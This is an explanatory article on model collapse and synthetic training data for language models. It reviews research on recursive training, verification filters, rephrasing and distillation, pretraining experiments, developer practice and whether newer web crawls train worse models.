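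Preventing total collapse takes far less human data than maintaining performance does, so these findings conflict less than they seem to. The amount of human data needed may also depend on the training method. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that trained models by giving less weight to words they already predicted with great confidence. These models reportedly tolerated 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they showed signs of collapse.

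Almost all this research studies a single model that learns from its own output, whereas the web contains text from many models. Wu and colleagues analyse networks of models that train on one another's output. They find that errors stay under control as long as every model in the network receives information, directly or through other models, from a reliable source such as human data. A model can thus remain stable even if all its training data are synthetic. But a direct link to a reliable source does not protect a model that also learns from another model trained only on its own output, because the second model's growing errors spread to the first.

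## The reply that AI developers train on synthetic data on purpose

Developers who make synthetic data on purpose try to tie it to a reliable source. They choose the model, the prompt and the material the model works from, and they can discard output that fails a test. They have no such control over the AI text they scrape from the web, although Yarin Gal points out in Communications of the ACM that people who post chatbot output tend to leave out what is false or makes no sense.

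### Rephrasing and distillation

In rephrasing, a model rewrites existing human documents, for instance as encyclopedia articles or lists of questions and answers. The model supplies the wording, but the facts come from the document. This changes the sampling problem behind model collapse, where a rare fact can vanish by chance when a model generates new examples from what it has learned. If the model rewrites every document once, the fact survives unless the model drops or garbles it.

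Models do garble facts. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample in which a model turned a shop page for a Porsche part into questions and answers. According to the page, the part has 100% more cooling area than the standard one. The model wrote a question asking for the standard part's cooling area, and answered that it is 100% more than the standard part's.

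In distillation, a stronger model writes training data for a weaker one. Hugging Face, which develops and hosts open AI models, used this method for its small model SmolLM3. Almost all the data it used after pretraining came from other models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Distillation helps small models catch up, but the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from. One way around this is to have a model write training data through a process with several steps. *Synthetic Data Distorts Models* reports that Meta got useful data for Llama 3.1 by running Llama 3.0 in such a process instead of having it generate the data directly.

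### Why a check adds information

Developers can also get training data that are better than the model's usual output by checking its answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 right. A checker passes 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, leaving 270 right answers and 70 wrong ones. About 79% of the remaining answers are right, up from 30%. The model produced the right answers, and the checker adds information about which ones they are. A checker that passed right and wrong answers equally often would leave the share at 30%, however many it discarded.

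The same checker helps less with harder questions. If the model is right only 1% of the time, about 8% of the kept answers are right. To raise that to 90%, the checker would have to pass no more than one in every 1,000 wrong answers. That is realistic for a program that checks mathematical proofs, but much less so for a person skimming essays.

A filter also changes the mix of questions. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of answers right, and half are hard, with 10% right. After the same check, hard questions supply only 18% of the kept answers. Verification therefore shrinks the tail unless the developer compensates by generating more answers to the hard questions.

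Developers can also use a model to grade its own output. Yunzhen Feng told Communications of the ACM about experiments that use a model's confidence in its own wording to discard weak output or to choose the best of several attempts. The results vary by case and are better when other models, human judgements or fixed rules contribute to the grade. This is plausible because a checker that shares the model's blind spots will catch few of its errors.

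### When the checker is biased

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when a developer repeatedly generates synthetic data, filters it with an imperfect checker and retrains. Like Gerstgrasser and colleagues, Yi, Liu and colleagues use linear regression. The checker has its own weights, which may be wrong, and accepts a label if it is close enough to what those weights predict.

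In a single round, the filter reduces the random error that the model inherited from its limited real data, but also pulls the model towards the checker's mistakes. Yi and colleagues prove that if the checker is accurate enough and there are enough synthetic labels, the retrained model is better than the one that generated them, even without new real data, an improvement that accumulation alone cannot achieve.

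Over many rounds, the model's weights converge to those of the checker. Each round shrinks the remaining distance by a constant factor, apart from sampling noise, which fades if the synthetic data sets keep growing. A stricter checker speeds up convergence but does not change the end point.

For example, suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the checker's value is 10.5 and the model starts at 9. If each round halves the distance to 10.5, the model's estimates are 9.75, 10.125, 10.31, 10.41 and so on. The error falls from 1 to 0.125 after two rounds, then climbs towards 0.5. The model ends up better than it began, but if it started at 9.8, with an error of 0.2, the same process would eventually make it worse. With an unbiased checker the error would fall towards zero, while a strongly biased one could leave the model far worse than it began.

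Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image model that started with only 500 real handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a checker kept the most realistic 10% of the model's output for each digit. The images improved quickly and then levelled off. The best model reached an error score of 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the checker, the images degraded severely. But the strongest checker was trained on all 60,000 real images, so it was largely passing on information from human data. With weaker checkers, the images stopped improving early or even got worse.

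In a second test, a small language model wrote news summaries, and the checker kept the one-eighth that overlapped most with human-written ones. The model trained on these improved for several rounds before levelling off, while a version trained on unfiltered summaries stayed near its starting score. Here too, the checker relied on human answers. A proof checker does not need them and is close to unbiased, so in mathematics a model can in principle go beyond its human data.

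Pablo Villalobos of Epoch AI told Communications of the ACM that the hope is for a "virtuous circle", in which each model generates better data for the next. In 2025 he was not yet sure that this was possible, but saw some signs that it could be.

### Meta's experiments

Most web text has no correct answer to check against, so synthetic data are much harder to verify in pretraining. Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied how well synthetic pretraining data work with hardly any checking. They trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch, on up to 200 billion tokens. The real data were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter model used these pages to generate three kinds of synthetic text: rewrites in the style of Wikipedia, rewrites as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters on topics taken from the pages. The only filter removed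 obviously malformed output, such as documents that were far too short or too long.

The team trained models on web text alone, on each kind of synthetic text alone, and on mixtures of web and synthetic text. They then measured test loss on a range of English text, including books, research papers and legal documents.

- With one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone at larger data budgets. At that rate, 20 to 40 billion tokens of the mixture would do the work of 200 billion tokens of web text.
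- Rephrased text alone gave no gain over web text.
- Textbook-style text alone did notably worse than web text. A mixture with two-thirds textbook text also did worse, but one with a third overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens.

A finer search found that the best share of rephrased text was about 30%. As the models being trained got larger, the mixture with two-thirds rephrased text fell slightly behind the one with a third, and the advantage of adding textbook text shrank. This agrees with the finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that synthetic data can harm larger models more. For generating the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model was better than a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one was no better than the 8-billion one, and its Wikipedia-style rewrites were worse.

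The synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web text, so it was missing a little of the distribution's tail, but models trained on the mixtures still had a lower average loss.

The results cast doubt on the claim that even 1% synthetic data eventually stops progress. Curves fitted to the training runs suggest that, with unlimited data and model size, a mixture containing one-third Wikipedia-style rewrites would reach a lower loss than web text alone. That is a long extrapolation, though, and it does not strictly conflict with the theorem behind the 1% claim. The theorem assumes that the real data match the test data, but raw web pages differ from books and legal documents, so the rewrites, though also imperfect, can correct some of the web text's flaws.

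The study also covers only one generation, so it does not show what would happen if the new models wrote the next batch of data.

Another weakness is the comparison with unfiltered web pages. Rewriting a messy page also cleans it up, and developers can get much of that benefit by filtering. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses a tougher baseline, filtered web text, and shows that rephrasing can beat good filtering but that tidying the prose is not enough. Most of the models in the study had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on 21 billion tokens, usually half rephrased and half filtered web text. The best collection of filtered web text gave an average score of 13.8 across 12 benchmarks. Only one of eight rewriting prompts from earlier work clearly beat that, and Wikipedia-style rewriting scored 13.1. Rewriting pages as maths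 problems, tables, tutorials or lists of common questions gave scores of 14.3 to 15.3, and the best data set in the study reached 17.2.

Niklaus and colleagues found gains at every synthetic share from 10% to 90%, with the best results at 60% to 80%, at least twice the share that Kang's team recommends. The choice of test probably explains part of the difference. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text, while many benchmarks consist of questions and answers, much like the rewritten pages. Niklaus and colleagues warn that data can match the format of the benchmarks better without being better data. On two benchmarks of everyday reasoning, their synthetic mixtures did worse than filtered web text.

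They also found that variety can matter more than correctness. When asked to write maths problems, Qwen 3 always included both a problem and a solution, but 7,619 of 10,000 outputs opened with the same word. Another small model, SmolLM2, gave a complete solution only 68% of the time, yet models trained on its more varied output performed better.

### What developers report

Developers now use synthetic data on a very large scale. DatologyAI, which prepares training data for other companies, reports in *Eating the Rainbow* that it combined more than 10 trillion synthetic tokens with 10 trillion tokens of selected web text for Arcee AI's Trinity models. That is at least 50 times as much synthetic text as in the largest run in Kang's study. According to Niklaus and colleagues, the team behind the Nemotron-CC data set rephrased two trillion tokens. Hugging Face has released 486 billion synthetic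 tokens of its own.

Other developers use synthetic data for particular skills. Kang and colleagues report that Meta trained Llama 4 on synthetic reasoning data in a separate stage between pretraining and the final stages. They also report that Microsoft's developers trained Phi-4 partly on textbook-style text and say this improved its reasoning, but acknowledge that such text can weaken factual grounding and increase the risk of made-up answers.

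The pretraining data still include a great deal of web text, and the synthetic part usually starts from human documents, so none of this resembles the replacement setting of the Nature study. The companies' choices suggest that they find synthetic data worth the cost, but those choices are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, and DatologyAI has a commercial interest in the method.

### Do newer web crawls train worse models?

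Carefully made synthetic data could help even if AI text scraped from the web does harm. A direct way to look for that harm is to train identical models on web text from different dates. Hugging Face did this for *FineWeb*, its 2024 account of a large web data set. It trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models on each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots, using 27 billion tokens per model. Some snapshots produced much better models than others, for reasons the team could not explain. The last few did well, even though phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "rich tapestry", had become much more common in recent snapshots. The team concluded that AI text did not seem to do drastic harm, at least in small training runs.

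That result is now out of date, because the web contains far more AI text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Its growth rates imply a share of about 7% in early 2024, when Hugging Face ran its test. The 24% estimate is more than twice the Pew Research Center's figure for July, probably in part because it corrects for AI text that detectors miss. AI text was also less common on sites with the largest number of important links (12%) than on those with the fewest (28%), so a developer who favours well-connected sites would take in less of it.

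More recent work does not settle the matter. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that models trained only on recent web text often predict the next year's web text better than models trained on all earlier years together, so newer crawls still help models keep up with the web. But the next year's text also contains AI writing, which a model trained on AI writing should be better at predicting. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes a small experiment that removed suspected AI text from training data. That text had not reduced accuracy, so the experiment could not show whether removing AI text restores lost accuracy.

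*What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses eight models with the same design and training set-up, each trained on web text collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024. Comparing these models could already provide a better test of whether newer text is worse, but the paper uses them to study which kinds of knowledge models learn late in training. The series also ends before the fastest growth in AI-generated text.

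### The capability record

AI models have continued to improve as AI text has spread across the web, so any harm from that text has not been enough to stop progress. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 and reached a new high of 174 in November 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of web pages with AI text rose from about 9% to 24% over roughly the same period.

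Sceptics can reply that scores might have risen further with cleaner data. Developers have also used more computing power and better training methods, which could hide some damage from synthetic data. In the regression example with fresh human labels, the error likewise kept falling even though the synthetic batches slowed progress.

The gains are also clearest where a developer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that many important kinds of training have no reliable check. They also cite theoretical work on using human preference as the check, in which repeatedly selecting the outputs people prefer eventually destroys variety. Benchmarks usually need answers that someone can mark, so an index built from them favours the same kinds of task and could keep rising even if models' prose became more uniform or their knowledge of obscure subjects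 shrank.

This objection does not account for all the gains, because models trained on the best mixtures in Kang's study predicted ordinary text better even though the synthetic data had barely been checked. But the improvement was an average over one generation of training, so it cannot rule out a slow loss of rare knowledge.
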